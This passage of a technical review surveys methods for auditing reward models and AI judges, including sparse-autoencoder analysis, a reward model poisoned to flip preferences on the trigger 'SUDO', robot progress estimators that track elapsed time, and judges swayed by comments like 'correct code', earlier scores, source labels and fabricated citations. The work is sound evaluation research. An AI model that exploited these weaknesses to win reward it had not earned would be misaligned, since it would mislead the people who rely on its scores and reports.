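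Mao and colleagues tested the split by planting a length bias. In 80% of their training pairs, people had preferred the longer answer. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for those pairs and fell for the rest, so the planted bias did appear in the prompt-free part, where it belonged. But the team knew to colour the plotted pairs by length. An auditor without that knowledge would see only that some pairs had large prompt-free gaps, and would have to read them to work out what they had in common.

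A large prompt-free gap can also be legitimate, since a garbled answer is worse than a clear one whatever the question. The study reports no false-alarm rate, and the split assumes that the two parts add up, which may not hold for every reward model. The split could also miss some indicators. For example, "I have migrated the database" fits only a few requests, so much of the reward for that claim might count as depending on the question. Once the auditor suspects an indicator, they could add it to the text and remove it to test whether it raises the reward.

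### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal state into parts that people can try to interpret. It learns to rebuild each state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, which often has more than ten thousand. Many of these entries, called features, respond to one recognisable thing, such as refusals or mathematical symbols. Without suspecting a particular indicator in advance, an auditor can list the features whose activation differs most between preferred and rejected texts, then read the passages that activate them.

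Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, did this with reward models trained to prefer safe answers. They ranked 16,384 features by

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the total activations of feature $i$ on preferred and rejected texts. The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and the team kept only the 32 with the highest rating. This step removed features that distinguished preferred from rejected texts but had nothing to do with safety. Those were the ones an auditor looking for indicators would want to read.

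*Preference Instability in Reward Models* comes closer to a test with a planted indicator. One of its four reward models had been trained on poisoned data to reverse its preferences whenever the word "SUDO" appeared in the prompt. For all four, the study also added a claim of being helpful and safe to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. It then trained classifiers to distinguish altered pairs from ordinary ones. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, a classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features was right 92.7% of the time for the trigger, compared with 54.3% for one that used the raw internal state. For the added text, the figures were 94% to 98% with sparse-autoencoder features and 69% to 79% with the raw state.

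The classifiers had learned from labelled examples of each kind of alteration, so the study shows that the features contain a trace of a known indicator. It does not show that an auditor would notice an unknown one. Even at 93% accuracy, most alarms could be false. If a classifier is right on 93% of both altered and ordinary pairs, and one pair in 100 is altered, 10,000 pairs produce 93 correct alarms and 693 false ones.

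The study also suppressed the features that had become most active in altered texts, which tests whether the reward model uses them. This restored the right preference in 95.1% of triggered pairs and preserved it in 95.6% of ordinary ones. In pairs with the appended claims, it restored the right preference in only 25% to 61% of cases, so those features explain only part of the models' reliance on the claims. *SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar method to formatting and also starts from pairs that differ in a known way. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score can be traced to a few features.

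Working out what a feature represents is harder than finding it. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on a language model's internal states as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions. A selected set of features separated the two groups cleanly, but these features may have reflected whether a solution was complete rather than how good its reasoning was. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only length, a properly closed reasoning section and the presence of a box reached an AUROC of 0.70.

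A simple word-based classifier did even better, scoring 0.75 on held-out solutions, and its strongest predictors of high reward included "boxed" and "final answer". An auditor could run such a classifier on high- and low-scored texts before training an autoencoder. Nagilla and colleagues studied a language model rather than a reward model, but a reward model's features could be just as easy to mislabel. An auditor can determine what a feature responds to by editing the text, for example by removing the box and leaving the reasoning unchanged.

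### Written descriptions of a reward model

The last approach describes the reward model in words without examining its internal state. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, an OpenAI method that searches for a written rubric that reproduces a reward model's choices when a judge applies it. A language model writes candidate rubrics, using feedback on its earlier attempts, and the judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics that bring the judge's preference probabilities closest to the reward model's.

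For a reward model trained on the preferences of ordinary chat users, the rubrics matched the model's choices on about 76% of new pairs. They described a preference for a confident tone that affirms the user's view, and for concrete results even with small errors. The rubrics for a second reward model, trained on experts' preferences, described a penalty for claiming actions the system had not taken, such as "email sent". A third reward model compared web pages, and its rubrics ranked content and layout above whether the page worked. In one example, the model preferred a page with broken buttons because the layout was better.

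These are useful candidates, and nobody had to name them in advance. But Sodhi and colleagues report no test with a planted indicator and no false-alarm rate. A criterion can help a rubric predict the reward model's choices even if the model doesn't use it. For instance, if confident answers tend to be more accurate, a confidence criterion can help predict the choices of a model that responds only to accuracy. The search can also miss rare indicators, because leaving them out barely lowers the rubric's agreement with the model. If false claims of success decide the reward model's choice in only 1% of pairs, a rubric that omits them loses at most one percentage point of agreement.

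*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by editing the answers. A language model, the explainer, reads two answers and describes behaviours that might explain why the reward model scored one higher. Another model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The team used the results to train the explainer further, then tested it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair.

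GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks 35% to 38% of the time, and those from the best trained explainer for each reward model passed 41% to 48% of the time. Poor rewriting may have caused some of the failures. Luck may also explain some passes, because edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both checks about a quarter of the time. Repeating the test with control edits would help separate real effects from chance.

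He and colleagues examined 50 pairs scored by one of the reward models and identified six suspicious behaviours, including padding, assertive wording and precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They added these behaviours to rejected answers and trained the model to keep preferring the better answers. The model's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the six behaviours accounted for about 2.5 points of the gain.

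## Do robot reward models follow the task or elapsed time?

Robot progress estimators give a robot feedback before an attempt ends. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a success signal at the end doesn't show which actions helped, changed nothing or undid earlier work. Developers usually put elapsed time into these estimators' training labels, so auditors don't have to search for a suspicious indicator.

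Labelling progress by hand is difficult, since it is unclear what percentage a half-folded towel deserves. Developers therefore often use time in successful demonstrations as the label. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, write this as

$$V(o_t) = \frac{t}{T}$$

where $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ steps. The label depends on nothing but time. A model that receives a whole demonstration as evenly spaced frames can read the label off each frame's position. A model that sees only the frames so far doesn't know $T$, but it can guess if the demonstrations have similar lengths. If they last 90 to 110 steps, dividing the step count by 100 gives an answer within 0.1 of the label at every step, without any use of the images.

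*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues for using time. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. From step $t$ of an optimal demonstration that ends at step $T$, the best possible total is $-(T-t)$, so the time remaining measures exactly how good the robot's current state is. But this covers only states on the expert's route. Even in expert videos, the rule can fail when two moments look alike. In one example, a hand is beside a drawer on its way in, four steps from the end, and again on its way out, one step from the end. A model that sees single frames predicts the average, 2.5. Earlier frames would distinguish the two moments, but they can also reveal how much time has passed.

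The harm from a reward model that tracks elapsed time depends on how developers turn its output into a reward. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot for the change in predicted progress, $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$, which is a form of potential shaping. If $p_t = t/T$, this reward is about $1/T$ whatever the robot does, so it gives no guidance. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewards the predicted progress itself at every step, adds a bonus for success, and then ends the attempt. With that reward, a model that tracked only elapsed time would reward the robot for delay. If $p_t = t/100$, a robot that succeeds at step 50 receives 12.75 before discounting, plus the bonus, while one that waits until step 100 receives 50.5 plus the same bonus.

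### A benchmark where time and the task disagree

Liang and colleagues published RRM-Bench-1K in November 2026 to test what robot reward models respond to. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot. Some videos show the same attempt as another video, but from a different camera or with a narrower instruction. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally.

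For each attempt, annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid part of the task. A program turned these events into a score for the task state at each moment. The score falls when the robot loses something it had achieved, which happens at least once in more than half of the attempts. The annotators also recorded whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task.

Four contrast suites collect discordant cases. Each suite specifies which of two judgments should be higher, or when a model should abstain, so the same test works for models with different output scales.

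| Suite | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | The robot wipes the table with an empty gripper | Score below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score below a correct placement |
| Lost achievement | The robot knocks over a shelf after putting a book on it | Withdraw the credit |
| Hidden evidence | A wrist camera misses an object being placed in a drawer | Abstain or report less certainty |

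The team tested 27 reward models. Nineteen were specialised for robotics, seven were general-purpose vision-language models, and one, Jev 1.14, gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

### What a clock scores

The usual metric for progress estimators is value-order correlation, introduced by Ma and colleagues. It measures how well predicted progress agrees with the order of frames in successful videos. Liang and colleagues calculated it for a control that outputs elapsed time divided by video length, without using the images. The control scored a perfect 1.000 and the best reward model scored 0.929, but the control scored zero on detecting setbacks.

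A second control always answers that progress is rising. The team tested 17,381 one-second steps in which the task state changed, and it rose in 90.2% of them. The control is therefore 90.2% accurate, compared with 86.5% for the most accurate reward model. The team's main measure, Macro-F1, is designed to expose such a predictor. For each direction, F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the true changes that the model detected, and its predicted changes that were real. Macro-F1 averages the two directions:

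$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2 \times 0.902 \times 1}{0.902 + 1} + 0\right) \approx 0.474$$

Even so, 9 of the 18 specialised models that could work from a single camera scored below 0.474.

For every metric, an audit should therefore also report the score of a baseline that is given only the indicator, such as the banner reader in the earlier example. If the baseline does well, a high score on that metric is no evidence that a model judges the outcome.

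### Setbacks and missing views

The table compares the clock with seven of the reward models. For pairs of attempts at the same task, the ranking column gives the share that the final scores order correctly minus the share they reverse. The two Claude and GPT models saw each video's frames in order.

| Reward model | Correlation with time | Ranking by final score | Setbacks detected | Predicted setbacks that were real |
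|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.000 | 0 | 0% | None predicted |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 24% | 70% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 24% | 74% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 4% | 21% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 27% | 28% |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.459 | 0.419 | 51% | 15% |

None of the 27 models detected setbacks reliably. Alarms from most of the specialised models were only somewhat more accurate than random alarms, which would be right about 10% of the time. The general-purpose models raised few false alarms but missed most setbacks. Asking them to compare two neighbouring frames, without the rest of the video, raised the share of setbacks they detected but also produced more false alarms.

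The labelling rule may account for some of the misses. About half of the 1,702 setbacks mark the end of a failed attempt at part of a task. The program gives provisional credit during such an attempt and withdraws it when the attempt fails, so a model that never gave the credit counts as missing the setback.

Liang and colleagues compared each model's detection rate for each kind of setback with its overall alarm rate, which is the detection rate expected if the model raised alarms at random. The general-purpose models beat this baseline by 10 to 36 percentage points when the robot dropped something, but by at most 4 points when it put an object in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback on video, but a model has to check the instruction to tell a wrong placement from progress. Most models did better on lost achievements. Robometer detected 55% of these, 40 points above its alarm rate,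 but the 66 examples came from only seven attempts.

Hiding the decisive evidence lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 models. In one successful attempt, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt a final score of 1.00 using the front camera and 0.04 using the wrist camera, which didn't capture the placement.

None of the tested interfaces let a model report that the decisive view was missing, so the test provides only limited evidence about whether the models can notice this. When the general-purpose models compared pairs of frames from views that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven reported progress on 55% to 99% of the changes, but the prompt forced them to choose between progress and regress. When the general-purpose models scored whole videos from such views, their scores stayed almost constant, which is sensible, although the direction test counted it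 as an error.

### Is it time or motion?

The team also looked at 131 attempts that included a setback or ended with the task incomplete. For 17 of the 27 models, the output correlated more with elapsed time than with the task state on most of these attempts. This was true of 75% of the attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the margins were small, and the median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every model.

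A higher correlation with time also doesn't prove that a model relies on time, because robots usually keep moving as time passes. At some moments, the robot had completed another action without improving the task state. When comparing pairs of frames, three of the general-purpose models predicted progress 9 to 10 percentage points more often at those moments than when the robot had completed no new action and the task state hadn't changed. These models seem to have treated the action itself as progress.

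Separating time from motion requires an edit that changes only time. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* describes such an edit for policies that remember past frames. The robot had to move a cube a given number of times and then press a button. Adding two five-second pauses, which changed nothing in the scene, cut its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50, mostly because it pressed the button too early. Keeping the pauses but hiding those frames from the policy's memory restored success almost to normal, so the memory of the pauses caused the failures, not the interruptions themselves.

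They also changed the time stamps in memory without adding a pause. Running the clock 1.5 times as fast cut successes to 18, and every failure was an early press. At half speed, the robot made extra repetitions. But a policy trained without time stamps still succeeded only 21 times out of 50 when pauses were added. Its memory held 32 frames sampled evenly over the attempt, so frames from a pause still took up places. Removing only the time stamps has the same problem as masking one copy of an indicator and leaving another.

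An auditor could apply the same test to a progress estimator by adding a recorded pause to a video and checking whether predicted progress rises. Adding an equally long stretch of movement that doesn't advance the task would test for reliance on motion.

### Choosing whole attempts

Final scores were much more useful than moment-by-moment ones. In 28 tasks, the attempts differed in how much the robot had completed by the end. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of these tasks, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder and 44% for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of attempts, all of those selected using Robometer's scores were fully complete, as were 93% of those selected using RoboReward's. In a random selection, 47% would have been fully complete.

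RoboReward managed this despite detecting only 4% of setbacks. VLAC-Cut, by contrast, had the highest F1 for setbacks of any specialised model using one camera, but it gave half of the failed attempts in the motion-without-effect and broken-constraint suites a final score as high as the median success. Flora-Rewarder did so for 3% of these attempts and Robometer for 9%, although there were only 34 such attempts.

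A baseline that uses only an attempt's duration would make the favourable result more convincing. The team's clock control divides elapsed time by the length of each video, so it gives every attempt the same final score and can't rank them. If failed attempts tend to run until a time limit, a model could rank attempts well from their length alone.

A reward model can select attempts well and still be unsafe to train on. Robometer chose only completed attempts here, but Luo and colleagues found that training a policy on its rewards made wrong-drawer failures more common.

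### Hiding the order of the frames

The simplest remedy is to prevent the model from inferring elapsed time from the order of the frames. Ma and colleagues found that when they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a video in order and asked what percentage of the task was complete at each frame, it tended to give steadily rising values for every video, good or bad. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames but keeps the opening frame as a reference, because many robot videos would look equally plausible in reverse.

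On simulated two-armed tasks, an attempt counted as a success if the model's predictions for its shuffled frames had an order correlation of at least 0.5. This was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded. Without shuffling, successes and failures produced nearly the same correlations. Shuffling also prevents a baseline from scoring well by using only each frame's position in the list. That position is unrelated to when the frame occurred, so the baseline would score about zero on average instead of 1.000.

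Newer models may have less need for shuffled frames. Liang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with frames shuffled and in order. With shuffled frames, it detected 42% of setbacks, but only 17% of its alarms were correct. With ordered frames, it detected 20% of setbacks, and 69% of its alarms were correct. It also ranked final scores much better with ordered frames (0.601 compared with 0.271). Shuffling may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts also differed, and the one for ordered frames told the model not to assume that progress keeps rising.

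*RynnValue* (2026) combines shuffling with irregular gaps between frames. It also withholds the model's earlier predictions, which the model could otherwise extend into a smooth curve without using the new frames. Reducing a model's use of time doesn't by itself make it recognise setbacks reliably. The 4B version has one of the lower correlations with time in the table and detected 51% of setbacks, but 85% of its alarms were false.

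ReWiND uses a milder version of the same idea. Its network needs some information about frame order to tell pushing from pulling, but a position code on every frame would let it "cheat". Zhang and colleagues therefore put a code on the first frame only. They also make artificial failures by playing a demonstration forward to a random point and then backwards, with labels that fall as the video rewinds. For example, a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to drop it during the rewind.

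They tested both choices on 17 simulated tasks the model had not seen. The last column shows whether the model ranked failures, near-successes and successes in the right order.

| Version of ReWiND | Correlation with time, successful demonstrations | Ranking of policy attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |

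Adding the position codes improved the usual metric but worsened the ranking, so a developer who looked only at the usual metric would have chosen the wrong version. The evidence for this effect is modest. The ranking score fell from 0.82 to 0.71, which, with three groups per task, amounts to about four swaps of neighbouring groups across all 17 tasks. Removing the rewound videos lowered the score by the equivalent of about nine swaps.

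### Learning from real setbacks

Rewound videos don't capture every kind of failure. Liang and colleagues point out that a real drop happens forward in time, so it may not look like a reversed grasp. Nie and colleagues add that repeating or reversing frames can't produce failure states that the demonstrations never contained. Recordings of real failures contain those states, but it is hard to assign each frame a percentage of task progress.

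*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) avoids the percentages by having annotators mark only the moment when a robot starts to correct a mistake. It then trains the model to score that moment lower than the moments before the mistake and after the recovery.

Event2Reward extends this to several kinds of event, including stalls and losses without recovery. Successful attempts without such events still have time-based labels, which set the scale. For a loss followed by a recovery, let $\bar p_a$ be the model's score before the loss, $\bar p_r$ its score after the recovery and $m$ a small margin. The penalty on the score $p_t$ in between is

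$$\ell(t) = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(\bar p_a, \bar p_r) + m\big)^2$$

Suppose a cup slips and the robot picks it up again, and the model's scores are 0.60 before the slip and 0.55 after the recovery. With a margin of 0.05, the score after the slip should be at most 0.50. A score of 0.58 is 0.08 too high, so the penalty is $0.08^2 = 0.0064$. Annotators don't have to decide how much progress was lost in the slip.

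Nie and colleagues compared three kinds of further training from the same starting model. The middle column gives the share of comparisons the model got right in 46 attempts with an unrecovered loss.

| Training signal | Comparisons right | Average range of scores within an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Event comparisons only | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Both | 54.5% | 0.510 |

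A model that tracked only elapsed time would get none of these comparisons right, because its score would never fall. The model trained only on time labels got 42% right, so such labels don't necessarily make a model track only time. The model trained only on event comparisons got the most right, but its scores varied too little to be of much use as a reward. The model trained on both kept the range of scores but still got almost half of the comparisons wrong.

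Combining the two signals helped policies learn. On four simulated tasks, the success rate averaged over training was 36.7% with both signals and 19.6% with time labels alone. It was 19.1% with the same mixture of recordings but no event penalty, so the extra data didn't cause the gain. On real robots, policies trained for 30 minutes with Event2Reward succeeded in 60.0% of attempts at three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for policies trained with Robometer.

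## Which of these tests work on reward models that score text?

Text is much easier to edit than video. An auditor can add or delete "I have checked this answer" without changing any other word. This makes counterfactual edits practical for many indicators in text, including a score or vote count from an earlier evaluation, a claim such as "all tests pass", a statement of confidence, a visible reference answer, and the name of an author or authority.

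A reward model can use length and formatting as shortcuts, but they aren't outcome indicators, because a neat list contains no claim that the answer is right. Some of the best-designed tests concern length and format, so their results don't show how a model treats a claim of success.

A policy can write some outcome indicators, such as a confident claim, into its answer, while others, such as an earlier score, usually come from the developer's software. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates cues inside an answer from cues in the surrounding prompt.

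### Claims of correctness

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested judges on programs submitted to a coding contest. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect program, and removed all comments. They then added a one-line comment at the top, either "correct code" or a remark implying that an expert had written the program. The table gives the results for Java, with accuracy averaged over correct and incorrect programs.

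| Judge | False-pass rate, no comment | With "correct code" | With expert comment | Accuracy, no comment | Accuracy with "correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 49.0% | 41.0% | 74.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.8% | 42.0% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.2% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 73.3% | 72.4% |

The expert comment serves as a rough control edit because it is also a single line. It had little effect, so the presence of a comment alone doesn't explain the rise in false passes. Asking the judges to write test cases before scoring didn't remove the problem.

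Claude's false-pass rate more than doubled, but its accuracy fell by less than one point, because it also accepted more of the correct programs (79.3% instead of 61.7%). *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate these effects. If $H$ is the share of correct work that a judge accepts and $F$ is its false-pass rate, the judge's ability to tell them apart is

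$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal curve. For Claude, $d'$ was 1.33 without the comment and 1.22 with it. The comment barely affected Claude's ability to distinguish good programs from bad ones, but it lowered the standard for accepting either. Ink on the skin had the same effect on the melanoma classifier.

These results seem to conflict with *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, in which an agent's closing message had no measurable effect on three newer judges. The studies used different judges, programs and wording for the claim, so they don't show which difference matters. Results for judges from 2024 and 2025 may not hold for current ones.

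### Declared confidence

Fein and colleagues give the clearest evidence on trained reward models that return a single number. All five models scored an answer lower when it was hedged, whether the answer was correct or wrong. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, because the hedge makes the error less misleading.

They also appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and noted which version earned the most reward. A well-calibrated model should prefer "high" mainly on questions where it can pick out the correct answer. The rank correlation between the preferred level and this ability ranged from almost zero to 0.35.

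Fein and colleagues then removed the directions in the models' internal states that represented the confidence levels. This raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing half as much left the second model's correlation unchanged. Some models evidently use declared confidence in a partly sensible way, and removing it completely can discard useful information.

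### Scores, votes and names

An earlier score can reach a judge when software sends a revised answer back for another evaluation. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this with 20 fixed texts and eight judges, making about 192,000 calls. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. One version of the prompt had no history, another described the text as a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and a random earlier score below 4.

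The third version clearly lowered the average score from seven of the eight judges compared with no history. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's score changed by only 0.01 points.

In the few judges and tasks examined more closely, adding the history changed the judges' scores a great deal, but the exact value of the earlier score seemed to matter little within the tested range. This pattern was clearest with GPT-4.1. An auditor who only compared an earlier score of 1 with an earlier score of 3 might therefore find almost no reliance, so the comparison also needs a version without any score.

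The earlier score may not be the sole cause either, because the third version also had a different attempt number from the second. The experiment shows that a low earlier score can make judges reject acceptable work. It did not test whether a high one makes them accept failed work, because every earlier score was below the acceptance threshold.

Tests for reliance on majority opinion usually show a judge two answers and a sentence such as "90% of people believe that $R_2$ is better". Zhou and colleagues started from 500 human-labelled comparisons for each type of cue and used a strong model to discard cases in which adding the cue had changed which answer was better. They counted only judgments that were right without the cue, so that a judge's ordinary mistakes wouldn't look like reliance. They found substantial biases across 11 prompted judges and seven models that return a single score,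 though the biases varied widely between models.

Judges that reason before answering seem more resistant to cues. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested several cues, including a majority cue, on 1,000 examples from RewardBench, a common benchmark of paired answers. Turning reasoning on made verdicts more consistent for every cue, and on difficult chat questions it raised consistency by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the cue. Consistency is a weaker measure than the one Zhou and colleagues use, because a verdict that is wrong both times counts as consistent.

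The usual majority test doesn't work on a reward model that scores one answer at a time, because the model's input doesn't show which answer is $R_2$. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) left reward models out of its experiments because five of its nine tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label. An auditor could instead write "nine out of ten readers found this answer correct" next to a single answer and measure the change in its score.

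Source labels can also affect verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled the two answers in each pair with different sources, then swapped the labels. On a set of creative-writing comparisons, swapping "human" and "LLM" shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 22%. Across the experiments, judges most favoured answers attributed to experts, followed by those attributed to other people, language models and unknown sources, in that order.

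The expert comments in Moon's experiment had much less effect, possibly because a judge can check a program from its text, while the quality of a story is a matter of opinion. The earlier scores in Kapetanovic's experiment also had their weakest effect on code reviews, at 0.05 points on average, against about 0.3 for the other three kinds of text. This pattern would fit the earlier calculation, in which an indicator gets more weight when other cues explain the labels less well, but neither study tested that explanation.

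An authority can also appear inside the answer. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds fabricated citations and institutional references to wrong answers and pairs those answers with correct ones. Such references are harder to audit than a name on a label because a real citation is evidence. A reward model that can't look up sources can distinguish real citations from fabricated ones only by whether the claim is plausible.

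### The reference answer

Many judges receive a reference answer and decide whether a candidate answer agrees with it. The developer wants the judge to rely on the reference, so the fault is too little reliance. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing the reference with a wrong answer. They wrote one candidate to match the original reference and another to match the replacement, then had 13 judges grade both candidates against both references.

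On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% for GPT-4o and from 98.6% to 49.3% for Qwen-3-30B. It fell less for the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, from 99.0% to 85.2%, and for GPT-5, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

A judge can score 50% without guessing if it rejects any candidate that conflicts with either the reference or its own knowledge, because it would then reject both candidates. A judge that ignored the replacement and used only its own knowledge would be wrong about both and score 0%. Lee and colleagues found the largest losses on candidates that matched the replacement, which fits a judge that rejects both. When the replacement was what the judge itself believed, accuracy hardly changed.

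The reference answer usually agrees with the judge's own knowledge, so high accuracy doesn't show that the judge uses the reference. Swapping the reference for a different answer creates cases where the two disagree. The experiment doesn't test the opposite fault, in which developers want a judge to assess the work itself but accidentally leave the answer key in its prompt.

A user's guess is a less reliable reference. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to questions that a reward model could answer correctly without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models scored the wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Correct suggestions serve as a control. With these, the AllenAI model chose the right answer 99.6% of the time, so its 58% agreement with wrong suggestions reflects the content of the suggestion. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, chose the right answer only 60%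 of the time even when the user had suggested it, so some of its 63% agreement with wrong suggestions may come from sensitivity to any change in the question.

A reference answer doesn't protect against every empty cue. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges rewarded answers containing only a familiar opening.

### Changing an attribute of the whole answer

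Adding or deleting a phrase works when the indicator is in that phrase. But an indicator such as confidence can also be spread across a whole answer, in its choice of verbs, its qualifications and the order of its points. To change the confidence, an auditor needs a language model to rewrite the text, and the model may also fix typos, tidy the layout or leave out details.

Reber and colleagues designed RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to cancel these side effects. RATE rewrites each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Let $\text{Re}(y,w)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ that has the attribute if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. The estimated effect for one answer is

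$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

and the average of $\delta$ over many answers estimates the model's reliance on the attribute.

Suppose a reward model gives 4 points to a clean answer, adds 0.5 if the tone is confident and subtracts 2 if there are typos. The rewriter always corrects typos, although nobody asked it to.

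| Answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, with typos | 2.5 | 4.0 (hesitant) | 4.5 (confident) |
| Hesitant, without typos | 4.0 | 4.5 (confident) | 4.0 (hesitant) |

Comparing the two originals suggests that confidence lowers the score by $4.0 - 2.5 = 1.5$ points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives $2.5 - 4.0 = -1.5$ for the first answer and $4.5 - 4.0 = 0.5$ for the second, an average of $-0.5$. Both this average and the estimate from the originals have the wrong sign. Comparing each answer's two rewrites gives the correct effect, 0.5, for both answers.

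Reber and colleagues tested RATE on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the review with a single rewrite therefore suggests an effect of −2, while RATE compares the two rewrites and finds none. As they added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to zero. When they applied RATE to several leading reward models, it gave a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did, so some reports of length bias may partly reflect other differences between those answers.

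The proof that the errors cancel assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. Both assumptions could fail for outcome indicators. A rewriter told to make an answer sound verified might invent a test result, and one told to remove that impression might delete a real one. RATE would then count the reward for the test result as part of the reward for the tone.

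A more basic risk is that the rewriter corrects the answer itself. If it fixes a bug in the first rewrite and keeps the fix in the second, the side effect cancels as intended, but the estimate describes the reward model's reliance on confidence expressed in correct answers. An auditor who cares about false passes needs an estimate for incorrect answers. Running the tests, or checking the final answer, after each rewrite would catch such corrections. Reber and colleagues applied RATE to sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, so how well it works for claims of success is still unknown.

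### Plain correct answers and polished wrong ones

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a stratified test for length and format. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. For most prompts, the same language model wrote both answers, so the correct one doesn't simply come from a stronger model. Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

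The benchmark groups these comparisons by which answer has the more elaborate style. For each of four models, the table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model scored the correct answer higher.

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
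| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the highest overall accuracy of the nearly 40 models tested. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, its accuracy was 46.6%, which is close to chance, but its choices weren't random, since it got 74.7% right when the styles matched. An elaborate style raised the wrong answer's score about as much as correctness raised the other's. For mathematics and code, its accuracy in the last column was only about 30%. SOLAR did best when the wrong answer was more elaborate, so it seems to penalise elaborate answers.

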